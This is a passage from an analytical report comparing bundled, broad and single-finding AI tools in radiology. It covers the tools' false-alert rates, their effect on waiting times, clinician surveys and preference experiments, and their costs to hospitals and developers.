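| September 2026 | a2z-Abdo-Triage | CT of the abdomen and pelvis | 10 |
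| September 2026 | DeepHealth Chest XRay | Chest X-ray | 4 categories |
| November 2026 | a2z-Omni-Triage | CT of the abdomen and pelvis | 9 |

Aidoc advertises 14 findings, made up of eleven new ones and three older ones (aortic dissection, large aortic aneurysm and free gas in the abdomen). The second bundle covers pneumothorax, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm again, and shoulder fracture or dislocation. According to the FDA summary, the bundle's sensitivity ranged from 94.8% to 97.8% and its specificity from 95.9% to 99.3%, on 772 scans.

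Some of the 26 findings covered by a2z's devices are closely related. The first device flags hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by blocked urine. The second flags a swollen ureter, which often accompanies hydronephrosis (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). The third flags moderate or severe hydronephrosis (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). A hospital running all three could receive three alerts about one blocked kidney.

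Unlike the others, DeepHealth's product marks suspected abnormalities on the image itself, in four categories: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities around the centre of the chest, and problems in the space around the lungs. Its foundation model was trained only on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), so it is clearly anatomy-specific.

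Every product in the table covers one type of scan and at most the trunk, including the bundle that Aidoc calls "comprehensive". Yalon describes CARE as a generic model built "for each modality and anatomy", which suggests several regional models rather than one whole-body model. In January 2026, Aidoc expected to extend CARE to all CT and X-ray work within 18 months. The FDA still clears tools for a single finding, such as the appendicitis tool from the Taiwanese company Ever Fortune.AI.

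### How many false alerts a bundle raises

Aidoc advertises a specificity of 98%. If errors are independent, a tool that checks for 11 findings, each at that specificity, raises at least one false alert on 20% of scans with none of them (1 − 0.98¹¹). With 14 findings, the figure is 25%.

The rounded average makes the tool look slightly better than the eleven actual specificities do. Those average 97.6% and give 24%, or 32% with the second bundle included. The same calculation for a2z's first tool gives 29% with only seven findings, mostly because of free air and hydronephrosis. The companies used different scans and definitions, so this doesn't show that Aidoc's tool is better.

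For a finding present in 1% of scans, a tool with 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity raises about 10 correct alerts and 20 false ones per 1,000 scans, so about one alert in three is correct. The share of correct alerts falls quickly for rarer findings. If one scan in 1,000 showed a spleen injury, Aidoc's tool, at its published accuracy, would raise about 14 false alerts for each correct one.

Bundling doesn't necessarily make the average alert less trustworthy. If each of the 11 findings were present in a different 1% of scans, the tool would correctly flag about 107 of every 1,000 scans and falsely flag about 177. About 38% of the flagged scans would deserve priority, a slightly larger share than with one finding. The radiologist would get many more alerts, but they would include more of the urgent patients. That share falls if the company adds rare findings to the bundle.

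Hospitals can also change the threshold. The next table shows average results from the FDA summary at three of the tool's five settings. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

| Setting | Mean sensitivity (%) | Mean specificity (%) | Scans without any of the 11 findings that get a false alert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity | 98.5 | 92.8 | 56 |
| Default | 97.1 | 97.6 | 24 |
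| Highest specificity | 92.1 | 99.7 | 3 |

Aidoc advertises "up to" 98.5% sensitivity and "up to" 99.7% specificity. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc files FDA submission for multitriage device* shows that these are the results at the two extreme settings, so a hospital can't have both at once.

### When the errors overlap

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A patient with metal implants, recent surgery or a lot of fluid in the abdomen might trigger false alerts for both an abscess and a bowel obstruction. However the errors overlap, the share of scans with a false alert at Aidoc's default setting must be between 4.3%, the highest single rate (for abscess), and about 27%, the sum of the eleven rates. The 24% estimate, which assumes independence, is near the top of this range, so the true share could be much lower but only slightly higher.

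The tool would raise about 27 false alerts per 100 scans with none of the findings, whether or not they fall on the same scans. If they cluster on a few scans, fewer scans have false alerts, and a radiologist can dismiss several at once.

Separate tools for the same findings might do somewhat worse than a bundle. Because tools from different companies learned from different data, their false alarms probably fall on different scans, so more scans would have at least one. Checks that share one model are more likely to raise false alarms on the same scans, but they are also more likely to miss disease together.

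Aidoc could measure how much the false alerts overlap by running all eleven checks on scans that radiologists had confirmed were free of every finding, and counting how many got an alert. The FDA summary reports results only for each finding separately. The 80% pass mark also applies to each finding, so it doesn't limit the share of scans that get a false alert. If eleven findings each had a specificity just above 80% and their false alerts were independent, up to 91% of unaffected scans would get at least one.

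### How alerts change the waiting list

Triage doesn't make radiologists read faster, so unflagged scans wait longer when flagged ones are read first. The summaries for both companies state that the tools do not lower the priority of any case, which is true only of how the software itself treats unflagged scans.

*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) treats this as a queueing problem in which radiologists are the servers and scans are the customers. In a simple version, one radiologist takes an average of 10 minutes per scan, with large random variation, and is busy 80% of the time. Scans arrive at random, and the radiologist always finishes the current scan before taking a flagged one. Without triage, the average wait is 40 minutes.

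| Scans flagged (%) | Average wait if flagged (minutes) | Average wait if not flagged (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 |
| 10 | 9 | 43 |
| 35 | 11 | 56 |
| 60 | 15 | 77 |

The average wait over all patients is 40 minutes in every row. Even with many false alerts, flagged patients wait much less than before. Most of the added waiting falls on patients who are not flagged, some of whom are urgent. If the software flags 35% of scans, a patient whose emergency it misses or isn't designed to detect waits 56 minutes instead of 40.

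Bundles therefore help more kinds of emergency patient than single-finding tools do, but they cause longer delays for patients whose emergency isn't on their list. A dissection tool flags few scans and barely delays anyone, but it doesn't help a patient with a torn bowel. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) notes that earlier work had neglected delays to patients with other urgent conditions, and it extends the queueing model to several diseases and several tools. It also models a ranked list, in which radiologists first read scans flagged for the most time-sensitive diseases. A hospital could use such a ranking to put a suspected dissection ahead of a kidney stone.

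The gain also depends on how busy the department is. If the radiologist in the example were busy only half the time, the average wait would be 10 minutes. With 35% of scans flagged, a flagged scan would be read about four minutes sooner.

### Aidoc's claim of ten times fewer false alerts

Aidoc says that its bundle produces "roughly an order-of-magnitude" fewer false alerts than other tools, but it is inconsistent about which tools. Its press release compares the bundle with the best single-condition products, while *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT*, also from Aidoc, compares it with an older generation of them. The reduction would be much more impressive against the best products.

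The press release cites only the FDA clearance, whose summary doesn't compare false alerts with those of any other product. The summary's only direct comparison with another tool is on notification time, where the older dissection tool was faster.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the published accuracy. At the default setting, the bundle falsely flags an average of 2.4% of negative scans per finding. A triage tool with ten times that rate, 24%, would have a specificity of 76%. That is below the FDA's 80% pass mark, so the tool could hardly be the best of its kind.

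According to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, an older Aidoc tool that flags pneumothorax on chest X-rays had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8% on 619 X-rays, so it falsely flagged 9.2% of negative cases. The bundle's average false-positive rate is about a quarter of that. For pneumothorax, the second CARE bundle falsely flagged 4.1% of negative scans, less than half the older tool's rate, at almost the same sensitivity. Even this comparison gives the newer tool an advantage, because air around the lung is easier to see on CT than on an X-ray.

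The claim might be true at a different setting. At its highest specificity, the bundle has an average false alert rate of 0.3%, about a tenth of the rate for a rival with 97% specificity, but its mean sensitivity is then only 92.1%. Moving the same tool from its most sensitive setting to its most specific one cuts the average false alert rate more than twentyfold without improving the model. A comparison of false alerts should therefore test both products at the same sensitivity and on the same unselected scans. Aidoc may have run such a test privately, but until it publishes one, hospitals should not count on a tenfold reduction.

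### Drafted X-ray reports at Northwestern

The best evidence here on a broad model in routine use comes from a study at Northwestern University in Chicago. Between November 2023 and April 2024, Jonathan Huang and colleagues put a model into their radiologists' normal workflow that drafts reports for plain X-rays of any body part, but not for other types of image. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes three parts to the evaluation.

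The first part measured documentation time in 23,960 X-ray studies, and the researchers matched the groups with and without a draft by type of study. Radiologists took an average of 159.8 seconds to document an X-ray with a draft and 189.2 seconds without one, a saving of 15.5%. If the groups were equal in size, saving 29.4 seconds on each X-ray documented with a draft would total about 98 hours, which fits the reported fall from 79 radiologist shifts to 67. Morton also gives a net saving of just over 63 hours, which doesn't fit as well. The study was not randomised, so part of the difference in documentation time could come from which cases radiologists chose to read with the draft.

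In the second part, other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in accuracy between those written with the drafts and those written without them. This rules out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one. With 400 reports in each group, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% would usually go undetected.

The third part tested alerts for unexpected pneumothorax that needed treatment. The model screened 97,651 studies and correctly flagged 78. Its sensitivity was 72.7%, so it missed about 29 cases. Its specificity was 99.9%, which implies roughly 100 false alerts, or between about 50 and 150 allowing for rounding. So between a third and three fifths of the alerts were correct, even though only about one study in 900 showed this kind of pneumothorax.

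The FDA studies can't show this side of hospital use. At the 90.8% specificity of the older Aidoc X-ray tool, the same 97,651 studies would have produced about 9,000 false alerts. A tool that screens every X-ray needs a much higher specificity than one used only on patients with suspected disease, and it will usually miss more cases as a result. The two sensitivities are not directly comparable because the Northwestern researchers counted only unexpected cases that needed treatment.

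The Northwestern study didn't include a chest-only or bone-only model, so we can't tell from it whether covering all body parts helped. A narrow tool has achieved a similar percentage saving. Diagnostic Imaging, the trade outlet Hall writes for, reported in September 2026 that software for assessing lung nodules on chest CT cut the median reporting time by nearly 15%, or more than three minutes per examination. That is over six times the saving per X-ray at Northwestern, because a CT scan takes much longer to report. But a tool for all X-rays can save time on every X-ray a department reads, while a nodule tool helps only with chest CT.

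### What is known about the bundles in use

Companies have published large adoption figures. Aidoc's software runs in nearly 2,000 hospitals and has analysed more than 120 million patient cases, according to Imaging Technology News in June 2026. These figures cover Aidoc's whole platform, including the older single-finding tools, so they don't show how many hospitals have switched to the bundle. Medicare now offers an add-on payment for the bundle. DeepHealth's European version reads more than 2.8 million chest X-rays a year.

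There is much less evidence on whether the bundles help patients. The published accuracy of the CARE and a2z bundles comes from the companies' own tests on past scans. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) said in its comments on the Harrison.ai petition that prospective trials of AI medical devices were still relatively lacking. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* reports that earlier studies of triage tools found faster treatment and better outcomes, but those studies predate the bundles, and a result for one disease doesn't carry over to eleven.

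Before relying on a bundle, a hospital could run the software for a month with the alerts hidden from radiologists, then compare the alerts with the final reports. This would give the local rate of false alerts per scan, including any overlap between findings, and the share of alerts that were correct. It would also catch scans that the software wrongly accepts, since Aidoc's tool selects scans by information stored in the file, which can name the wrong body part. The American College of Radiology warns that many small and community practices lack the resources for this kind of checking and will have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances.

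## What clinicians say they want

Clinicians are rarely asked in surveys whether they would prefer one AI model for many body regions or a separate model for each. The closest question is in *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024), a survey emailed to about 28,000 members of the European Society of Radiology, of whom 572 (2%) replied. Of those, 40% expected radiologists to concentrate more on their own subspecialties, with AI giving no help on examinations outside them, 36% expected no change, and 24% expected less specialisation. These answers are predictions rather than preferences, and the first combines two claims, so a radiologist who agreed with only one of them had no good option.

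Respondents could also pick up to three uses of AI that they considered most relevant. The most common choice was screening people without symptoms (52%), while 26% chose detecting incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan. Screening tools usually look for one disease in one organ, while a tool for incidental findings has to be broad, so this is weak evidence that more radiologists had narrow tools in mind than broad ones.

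In *Perceptions and attitudes towards AI among trainee and qualified radiologists*, a survey at South African training hospitals, 89% of respondents disagreed that AI could independently reach a diagnosis across all types of scan and disease. The same percentage doubted that AI could reach a reliable diagnosis without a radiologist, so the first result may reflect doubt about AI working alone rather than about how many types of scan and disease it can handle.

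### A choice experiment with German radiologists

Most people will say they want a tool to be fast, accurate and cheap, so researchers use discrete choice experiments to learn how people trade these features against one another. The researchers describe hypothetical products by a few features, and each person repeatedly picks one product or none. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature adds to a product's utility, a number for how attractive it is. The chance of picking a product is e raised to its utility, divided by the sum of the same quantity for every option, including "none". If one product's utility is 0.5 higher than another's, people who pick one of the two should pick the first about 62% of the time.

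von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, ran such an experiment with 114 German radiologists between September 2020 and March 2021. Each made ten choices between two tools and the option of neither. The tools differed in provider, application, quality, time saved and price per scan. The table gives some of the differences in utility, calculated from the published estimates.

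| Change in the tool | Change in utility |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis 50% faster instead of 10% faster | +0.83 |
| Diagnosis 30% faster instead of 10% faster | +0.47 |
| Finds abnormalities the radiologist would miss, instead of only those the radiologist would find | +0.48 |
| Marks lung, liver and kidney lesions, instead of sorting mammograms | +0.21 |
| Marks lung, liver and kidney lesions, instead of shortening MRI scans | +0.69 |

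von Wedel and Hagist measured an attribute's importance by the gap between its best and worst levels. On that measure, time savings made up 38% of the total and quality 22%, so they concluded that radiologists cared more about saving time than about detecting more abnormalities. However, the ranking depends on the range of savings on offer. Going from 10% to 30% faster was worth almost exactly as much as better detection. The drafted X-ray reports at Northwestern saved 15.5%, and at that size the same estimates would put better detection ahead.

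The paper's average adoption probability of 81% also needs adjusting because it leaves out price. At the middle price of €6 per scan, the same model gives a probability of about 62% that a radiologist would choose a tool with average features over no tool. When von Wedel and Hagist asked the radiologists directly, only 35% said they planned to invest in AI in future, and 46% were unsure. Recruiting through the mailing lists of two professional associations probably attracted people already interested in AI, and three quarters of the respondents worked outside hospitals.

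Breadth was not one of the five attributes, but it differed a little between the two applications. The tool for routine diagnosis marked lesions in the lungs on CT and in the liver and kidneys on MRI, while the screening tool covered only the breast. With everything else equal, the model predicts that radiologists would choose the routine tool over the screening tool about 55% of the time. Breast imaging specialists favoured the screening tool significantly more than other respondents did. The two tools also did different jobs, so breadth may not be the reason for the preference. When designing the experiment, von Wedel and Hagist discarded tools for brain and prostate scans because they wanted an application that most radiologists would use routinely.

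### The option that covered the whole scan

An early version of the experiment came much closer to testing breadth. One attribute was whether the tool, besides doing its main job, would analyse every other area of the scan and automatically propose possible diagnoses. von Wedel and Hagist piloted this version with five radiologists, three from hospitals and two from outpatient practices. The five chose tools with this feature less often and said they doubted that anyone could build it. Their doubt outweighed the other attributes in their choices, so von Wedel and Hagist removed the feature before running the experiment with the 114 radiologists.

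The doubt was reasonable in 2020, but it is much less reasonable now that companies sell bundled triage products and Northwestern's model drafts reports on X-rays of any body part. The bundles still don't propose possible diagnoses, which the tool in the pilot would have done. Some radiologists remained sceptical for years. *It is Not Time to Kick Out Radiologists*, a December 2024 commentary, argues that no approach had yet given AI a human radiologist's skills across organs, and describes filling the gaps with countless single-task models as draining.

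The pilot is therefore weak evidence on whether radiologists would want a whole-scan tool that works. Still, the five chose tools with the failing extra feature less often than tools without it, although such a feature should do no harm if the radiologist can ignore it. They may have stopped believing the rest of the offer, or they may have expected to waste time checking poor suggestions. The second worry applies to real products. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the RSNA, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are false. A tool that covers more findings gives them more detections to check.

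von Wedel and Hagist also dropped automatic report writing, which the experts ranked as less important than the other attributes. Several companies now sell it, so what a few experts said in 2020 was a poor guide to the market even for a feature they believed in. Researchers could now repeat the experiment with the number of body regions as an attribute, and describe real products to the respondents.

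### What breast radiologists asked for

Specialist tools are the norm in breast screening, so radiologists in that field can say what they expect from them. For *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022), Nathaniel Hendrix and colleagues invited 150 US radiologists to take part in a choice experiment, and 66 did. Each made eight choices about tools that detect cancer and eight about tools that predict a woman's future risk of it. In each choice, they could pick either of two hypothetical tools or reading without AI.

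For detection, the radiologists preferred a tool with 94% sensitivity that marked fewer than 25% of examinations. If five of every 1,000 women screened had cancer, a tool near that limit would mark nearly 250 of their examinations to find about five cancers, so the radiologists were willing to look at many false marks. They also wanted the marks to appear only after they finished their own reading. For predicting risk, they preferred models that used clinical data as well as the images.

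Between 46% and 60% of the respondents intended to adopt any of the tools on offer. Another 26% to 33% were enthusiastic but lost interest if the features didn't suit them. Allegretto's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* reports that Hendrix's team calls this group "dissuadable" and advises practices to choose tools that meet its needs. Every option was a breast tool, so the experiment can't show whether these radiologists would accept a broader model. It suggests that a generalist model would have to match specialist tools on details such as when the marks appear, which average accuracy across many organs doesn't measure.

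Breast radiologists who have used AI report smaller benefits than those who have not used it expect. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* describes a survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, published in August 2026. About 47% had installed AI to detect breast cancer.

| Benefit | Non-users who expected it (%) | Users who reported it (%) |
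|---|---|---|
| Fewer women recalled for more tests | 59.3 | 34.7 |
| Fewer biopsies | 36.4 | 9.1 |
| Less burnout | 56.0 | 29.4 |

The two columns come from different people, who may work in different kinds of practice. Still, the gaps are large, which is a reason to give less weight to any experiment in which people choose among hypothetical tools. The German radiologists valued a 50% faster diagnosis that no real tool had to provide.

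### A radiology-trained language model

Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, compared a specialised model with a general-purpose one. A radiologist's report usually lists findings and ends with an impression, a short summary for the doctor who ordered the scan. The study used 200 reports on CT scans of cancer patients, 50 from each of four abdominal radiologists at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Two language models wrote an impression for each report from its text alone. One was a commercial model from Rad AI, fine-tuned on two to five years of each radiologist's past reports. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which received detailed instructions but no further training.

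Clinicians then compared the two machine-written impressions with the original, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose each type as their favourite, calculated from the published differences.

| Readers | Original (%) | Rad AI's model (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four radiologists who wrote the reports | 52.5 | 43.5 | 4.0 |
| Three other radiologists | 42.5 | 43.8 | 13.8 |
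| Three oncologists | 30.4 | 35.8 | 33.8 |

Radiologists clearly preferred impressions from Rad AI's specialised model to GPT-4.1's, but accuracy doesn't seem to be the reason. They rated both models' impressions and the originals about equally correct, and GPT-4.1's slightly more complete. The main difference was length. GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words, Rad AI's 34 and the originals 41. The oncologists, for whom radiologists write impressions, had no significant preference and found GPT-4.1's slightly clearer. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the same reports as Rad AI's model might have made its impressions shorter, and OpenAI has since replaced it with stronger models.

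Rad AI paid for the research, and seven of the 14 authors worked for the company or had a contract with it. According to the paper, the funder had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript. But all five people who did the statistical analysis list Rad AI as an affiliation, and one of them wrote the first draft. The outside radiologist quoted in TechTarget's *Why radiologists prefer domain-specific AI over generic AI* has used Rad AI's products for five years. The blind ratings give some protection against bias, but the company chose the competitor and prompt.

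The study is about specialisation in language and style, not in anatomy. According to TechTarget, Rad AI trained its model on more than 500 million radiology reports, which probably cover most of the body. That makes the model closer to a generalist than to an anatomy-specific model, as those terms are used for imaging models. The result suggests that radiologists want a model to write the way they do, but it gives no reason to prefer a separate model for each organ.

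### Too many applications

For *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people in one Swedish radiology department about a tool the paper calls AI-Doc. One radiologist said it was hard to choose among the "hundreds of products on the market". Others said that licences and hardware cost millions, and that the IT department could take up to a year to give a final answer. One thought it often took another year to set everything up as desired. The hospital had checked the software on its own past cases before using it.

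If every product needs this much work, a bundle could save a hospital much of it, although the hospital would still have to check each finding. But nobody in the published interviews asks for a broader tool. The 12 interviewees were volunteers who had experience with one product and were mostly pleased with it.

Emergency doctors have a similar problem with bedside ultrasound. In *Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Ultrasound*, Ferre, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that clinicians have to buy separate applications, which are hard to fit together and quickly become expensive. The eight specialists who wrote the paper are giving their own judgement, based partly on an international survey of 1,154 health professionals. They want software that works as one system but also say that ultrasound images need task-specific models, and they evidently see no conflict between the two.

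A platform can run many specialist models and show their results on one screen. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist reading one chest CT with three AI tools. One writes its findings into the image archive, another posts a score in its own list, and the third needs a separate login. Putting the results in one place would solve this, whether they came from one model or three. Training a model on more body regions would not, because all three tools deal with the same scan.

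### What hospitals buy

Clinicians often use tools that someone else pays for. In the survey by Zanardo and colleagues, 48% of respondents used AI in their clinical work, but only 9% knew of a dedicated AI budget in their department. Half named cost as a main barrier. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports a market-research company's finding that insurers' payments determine which imaging tools spread widely, and that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI to increase capacity. The German radiologists also wanted to save time, but radiologists may want shorter days while their hospital wants more scans.

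AI tools don't always reduce workload as much as buyers hope. In the European Society of Radiology's earlier *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists’ practical experience with AI*, only 23% of respondents found AI for prioritising scans very helpful in reducing workload. Tools that detect a single finding can also disappoint. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 12 of 65 radiologists using software to detect bleeding in the skull agreed that its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

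Antonopoulos reports on a network of 20 centres that processed nearly 400,000 imaging studies with AI between January 2021 and June 2025. About 91% of its radiologists used the tools, mostly for images of bones and joints, and injury X-rays alone accounted for 37% of use. The members surveyed by the European society had expected AI to have the greatest effect in breast and cancer imaging. Injury X-rays are numerous and quick to read, and the network's reporting times for them fell by 33%, compared with 16% for knee MRI.

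These figures don't show that radiologists prefer narrow tools or that demand for broad ones is lacking, because few broad tools were on sale in those years. The next few years' figures will also be hard to interpret, because hospitals may buy Aidoc's bundle for Medicare's add-on payment, whether or not their radiologists would have chosen it.

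## What each approach costs

The licence fee is only part of what AI software costs a hospital, which also pays to install the software, check it and deal with its alerts. Developers pay for data, computing and regulatory studies, and have to recover that money through their prices. A broad tool can save a lot on costs that grow with the number of tools, such as installation, but much less on those that grow with the number of findings, such as dealing with alerts.

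| Cost | Who pays it directly | What it mainly grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Data and expert labels | Developer | Findings |
| Computing to train the model | Developer | Separately trained models |
| Regulatory studies | Developer | Findings |
| Regulatory fees | Developer | Applications |
| Licences | Hospital | Tools, and scans if the vendor charges per scan |
| Computing to run the software | Hospital or vendor | Tools and scans |
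| Integration with hospital systems | Hospital | Tools |
| Local validation | Hospital | Findings |
| Monitoring | Hospital | Findings and updates |
| Clinician time spent on alerts | Hospital | Findings and scans |

The simplest saving is in regulatory fees. A 510(k) application costs $28,653 in fiscal 2027, or $7,163 for a small business, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. Aidoc needed one application for its eleven findings, whereas eleven separate applications would cost about $315,000 at the standard rate. The studies needed for the application shrink much less, because Aidoc still had to test each finding separately, although it used many scans for more than one.

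Integration work grows with the number of tools because each vendor may bring its own servers, logins and training, along with a connection for the hospital to maintain. In the Swedish department that Nilsen and colleagues studied, a local server removed patients' identities from the images and sent the images to a cloud service, which returned the results. One radiologist complained that the software often froze or logged users out.

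The work of validating a model locally depends on how many findings it covers and how rare they are. To measure a sensitivity of about 95% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 73 patients with the disease. If one scan in 100 shows the disease, the hospital has to search about 7,300 scans to find them. It can use the same scans to test several findings, but an expert still has to determine the correct answer for each finding.

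Dismissing false alerts costs relatively little. At its default setting, Aidoc's tool raises about 27 false alerts per 100 scans that contain none of the findings it looks for. If a department has 20,000 such scans a year and a radiologist takes 30 seconds to dismiss each alert, the false alerts would take 45 hours a year and cost €4,500 at €100 an hour. Eleven separate tools with the same specificities would cost the same in radiologist time.

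### Training costs

Computing for retinal models is cheap. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (Engelmann and Bernabeu, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training run for RETFound and two later models.

| Model | Retinal images | Hardware | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | 904,170 | Eight data-centre processors for two weeks | About $10,000 |
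| DERETFound | 150,786 real, over a million synthetic | Eight data-centre processors | About $14,000 |
| RETFound-Green | 75,000 | One gaming graphics card | Under $100 |

DERETFound used fewer real images than RETFound but cost more, because its developers first had to train another model to generate synthetic ones. Engelmann and Bernabeu compared both with their own model, RETFound-Green, on datasets from Brazil, India and China. RETFound-Green was significantly better than both others in 68 of 119 comparisons, DERETFound in 21 and RETFound in 13. The researchers calculated significance from 100 resamples of the same test images, which overstates it, as in Hou and colleagues' retina tests. The results are still good evidence that RETFound-Green, the cheapest of the three, is not generally worse.

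These estimates leave out failed experiments and the cost of collecting the images. RETFound and DERETFound also started from weights that other researchers had already trained on ordinary photographs. Even so, $10,000 spent once is no more than a hospital might pay each year to license a single application. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* (Kocak, Ponsiglione and colleagues, 2025) puts the annual licence fee at roughly €10,000 to €100,000, before deployment costs. Models for 3D scans need far more computing than retinal models, so the comparison would be less favourable for them.

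Labels can cost much more than computing. If one expert labels an image per minute and costs €100 an hour, the 2,264 images in the smallest dataset that Isztl and colleagues used would cost about €3,800 to label, and the 143,669 in the largest about €239,000. Pretraining can improve accuracy when labels are limited. On the smallest dataset, pretrained networks averaged 98.1% accuracy and networks trained from scratch averaged 87.4%. The two groups contained different networks, but matched pairs also show a gain, from about 4 percentage points for one design to 20 for another.

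The experiment doesn't show how many labels pretraining saves, because Isztl and colleagues didn't measure how many more images the networks without pretraining would have needed to match the pretrained ones. The gain from pretraining also depended on more than the number of images, since the largest average gain, 18 points, was on the largest dataset, which was for grading diabetic retinopathy.

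Developers can get most of this benefit without paying for a specialist model's pretraining. Isztl and colleagues' compact networks, with 27 to 29 million parameters, started from freely available weights trained on ordinary photographs. RETFound was more accurate only at grading diabetic retinopathy, where it scored 1.5 points higher with a network about eleven times as large. Model size also affects running costs for as long as hospitals use the model. On the same hardware, Engelmann and Bernabeu's small model processed 16 images a second and RETFound processed 6.

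Old software can also make a cheap model unusable. RETFound requires a version of the Python programming language that no longer gets official support. Engelmann and Bernabeu could not use RETFound in a Scottish "safe haven", a secure computing environment, because the IT team considered that version a security risk.

### The case against buying many narrow tools

Siddhant Dogra, a radiology resident at New York University, and colleagues made an economic argument for broad models in a September 2025 commentary in *Radiology*. Vendors usually sell AI by subscription and charge by site, workstation, radiologist or study. Some charge up to $100,000 per tool, and a hospital would need many tools to cover what a radiologist does. According to Radiology Business' *Experts push for new generalist radiology AI models*, Dogra and colleagues warn that at some point a health system "may find it cheaper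 to hire an additional radiologist".

Dogra and colleagues also expect costs beyond the licence to grow. Each new tool can require more hardware and bring its own faults and repairs. Vendors price their products differently, which makes offers hard to compare, and a hospital that spreads its spending over many vendors has less power to negotiate a bulk discount. Hospitals also struggle to set a budget because they can't predict which tools will come onto the market. With a single broad tool, a hospital would choose, install and adapt to the software once, according to HealthManagement's summary, *Generalist radiology AI advancing finance operations and care*.

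*Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening* estimates that reading one X-ray in India costs $1.21 with a radiologist, $0.36 with the AI tool qXR and $0.26 with another tool, Genki. One narrow tool is therefore much cheaper than a radiologist, but four at qXR's price would cost $1.44, which is more than the radiologist. The radiologist can also notice problems that none of the four tools is designed to detect.

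The commentary's corresponding author is Pranav Rajpurkar, whose company, a2z Radiology AI, sells bundles of findings. This commercial interest is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

The weakest point of the cost argument against narrow tools is its assumption that they are inherently expensive. Prices depend on what vendors decide to charge, and a company could sell 14 narrow tools for one fee or charge for a broad tool by the finding. Dogra and colleagues argue that platforms hosting many vendors' tools don't fully solve the problem of rising prices. That is plausible, since each vendor still wants to be paid, but a platform does remove much of the repeated integration work.

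### Checks, updates and unwanted findings

A broad tool still needs testing for each finding, and Dogra and colleagues accept that hospitals would have to keep reviewing its performance and watching for changes in their data. They expect generalist models to adapt to such changes more easily because, as Carey reports, these models can learn a task from a few examples. This prediction is about future models, since hospitals can't teach today's bundles new findings this way.

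Neither approach has a clear advantage when vendors release updates. Suppose a hospital wants software to detect 14 findings, and every vendor updates its product twice a year. With a separate tool for each finding, the hospital gets 28 updates a year and has to recheck one finding after each. With one broad tool, it gets two updates but has to recheck all 14 findings each time, which is also 28 checks. The checks would still be easier to organise with a single installation.

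The two approaches carry different risks, however. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a fault, and a fault in the broad tool affects every finding, the expected number of findings affected is the same for both, about 0.56 a year. Separate tools have a 43% chance of at least one fault in a year, but each fault affects only one finding. The broad tool has only a 4% chance, but a fault would affect all 14 findings. A hospital would probably notice a fault in the broad tool sooner, but it would have no other tool to use in its place.

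A hospital may also pay for findings it doesn't need. A children's hospital has little use for alerts about aortic aneurysms, and a clinic that doesn't treat injuries has little use for alerts about torn spleens. These unneeded findings also produce false alerts, which take time to review.

### Fourteen tools on one scan

The lowest price in von Wedel and Hagist's choice experiment with German radiologists was €3 per study. At that price, 14 separate tools, to match the 14 findings Aidoc advertises for its bundle, would cost €42 per scan. German statutory insurance paid an average of €65.19 for a CT scan, so the tools would take 64% of the payment, and the rest would have to cover the scanner, the staff and the radiologist. At €6 per tool, the software would cost €84, more than the whole payment.

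Hospitals are unlikely to pay exactly this amount. The prices in the experiment were hypothetical, and von Wedel and Hagist note that radiologists rarely pay per study because vendors usually negotiate long-term contracts. One of the tools in the experiment also marked lesions in several organs, so €3 is not a price per finding. A hospital also would not run all 14 tools on every scan. Still, the example shows why per-scan charges suit a hospital with one or two tools better than one with many. The radiologists' choices imply that they would pay about €3 more per study for a tool that finds abnormalities they would miss, far less than €42.

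### A break-even formula

A hospital can compare the two approaches using its own figures. Suppose it wants software to report k findings and could buy one narrow tool for each. Each narrow tool has a fixed yearly cost F, for the licence and integration, and a charge c per scan. The broad tool reports M findings and has a fixed yearly cost G and a charge g per scan. Validating and monitoring one finding costs v a year with either approach, and the hospital runs the software on N scans a year.

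The narrow tools cost k(F + v + cN). The broad tool costs G + Mv + gN, because the hospital has to check every finding it reports. The broad tool is therefore cheaper when

k > (G + Mv + gN) / (F + v + cN)

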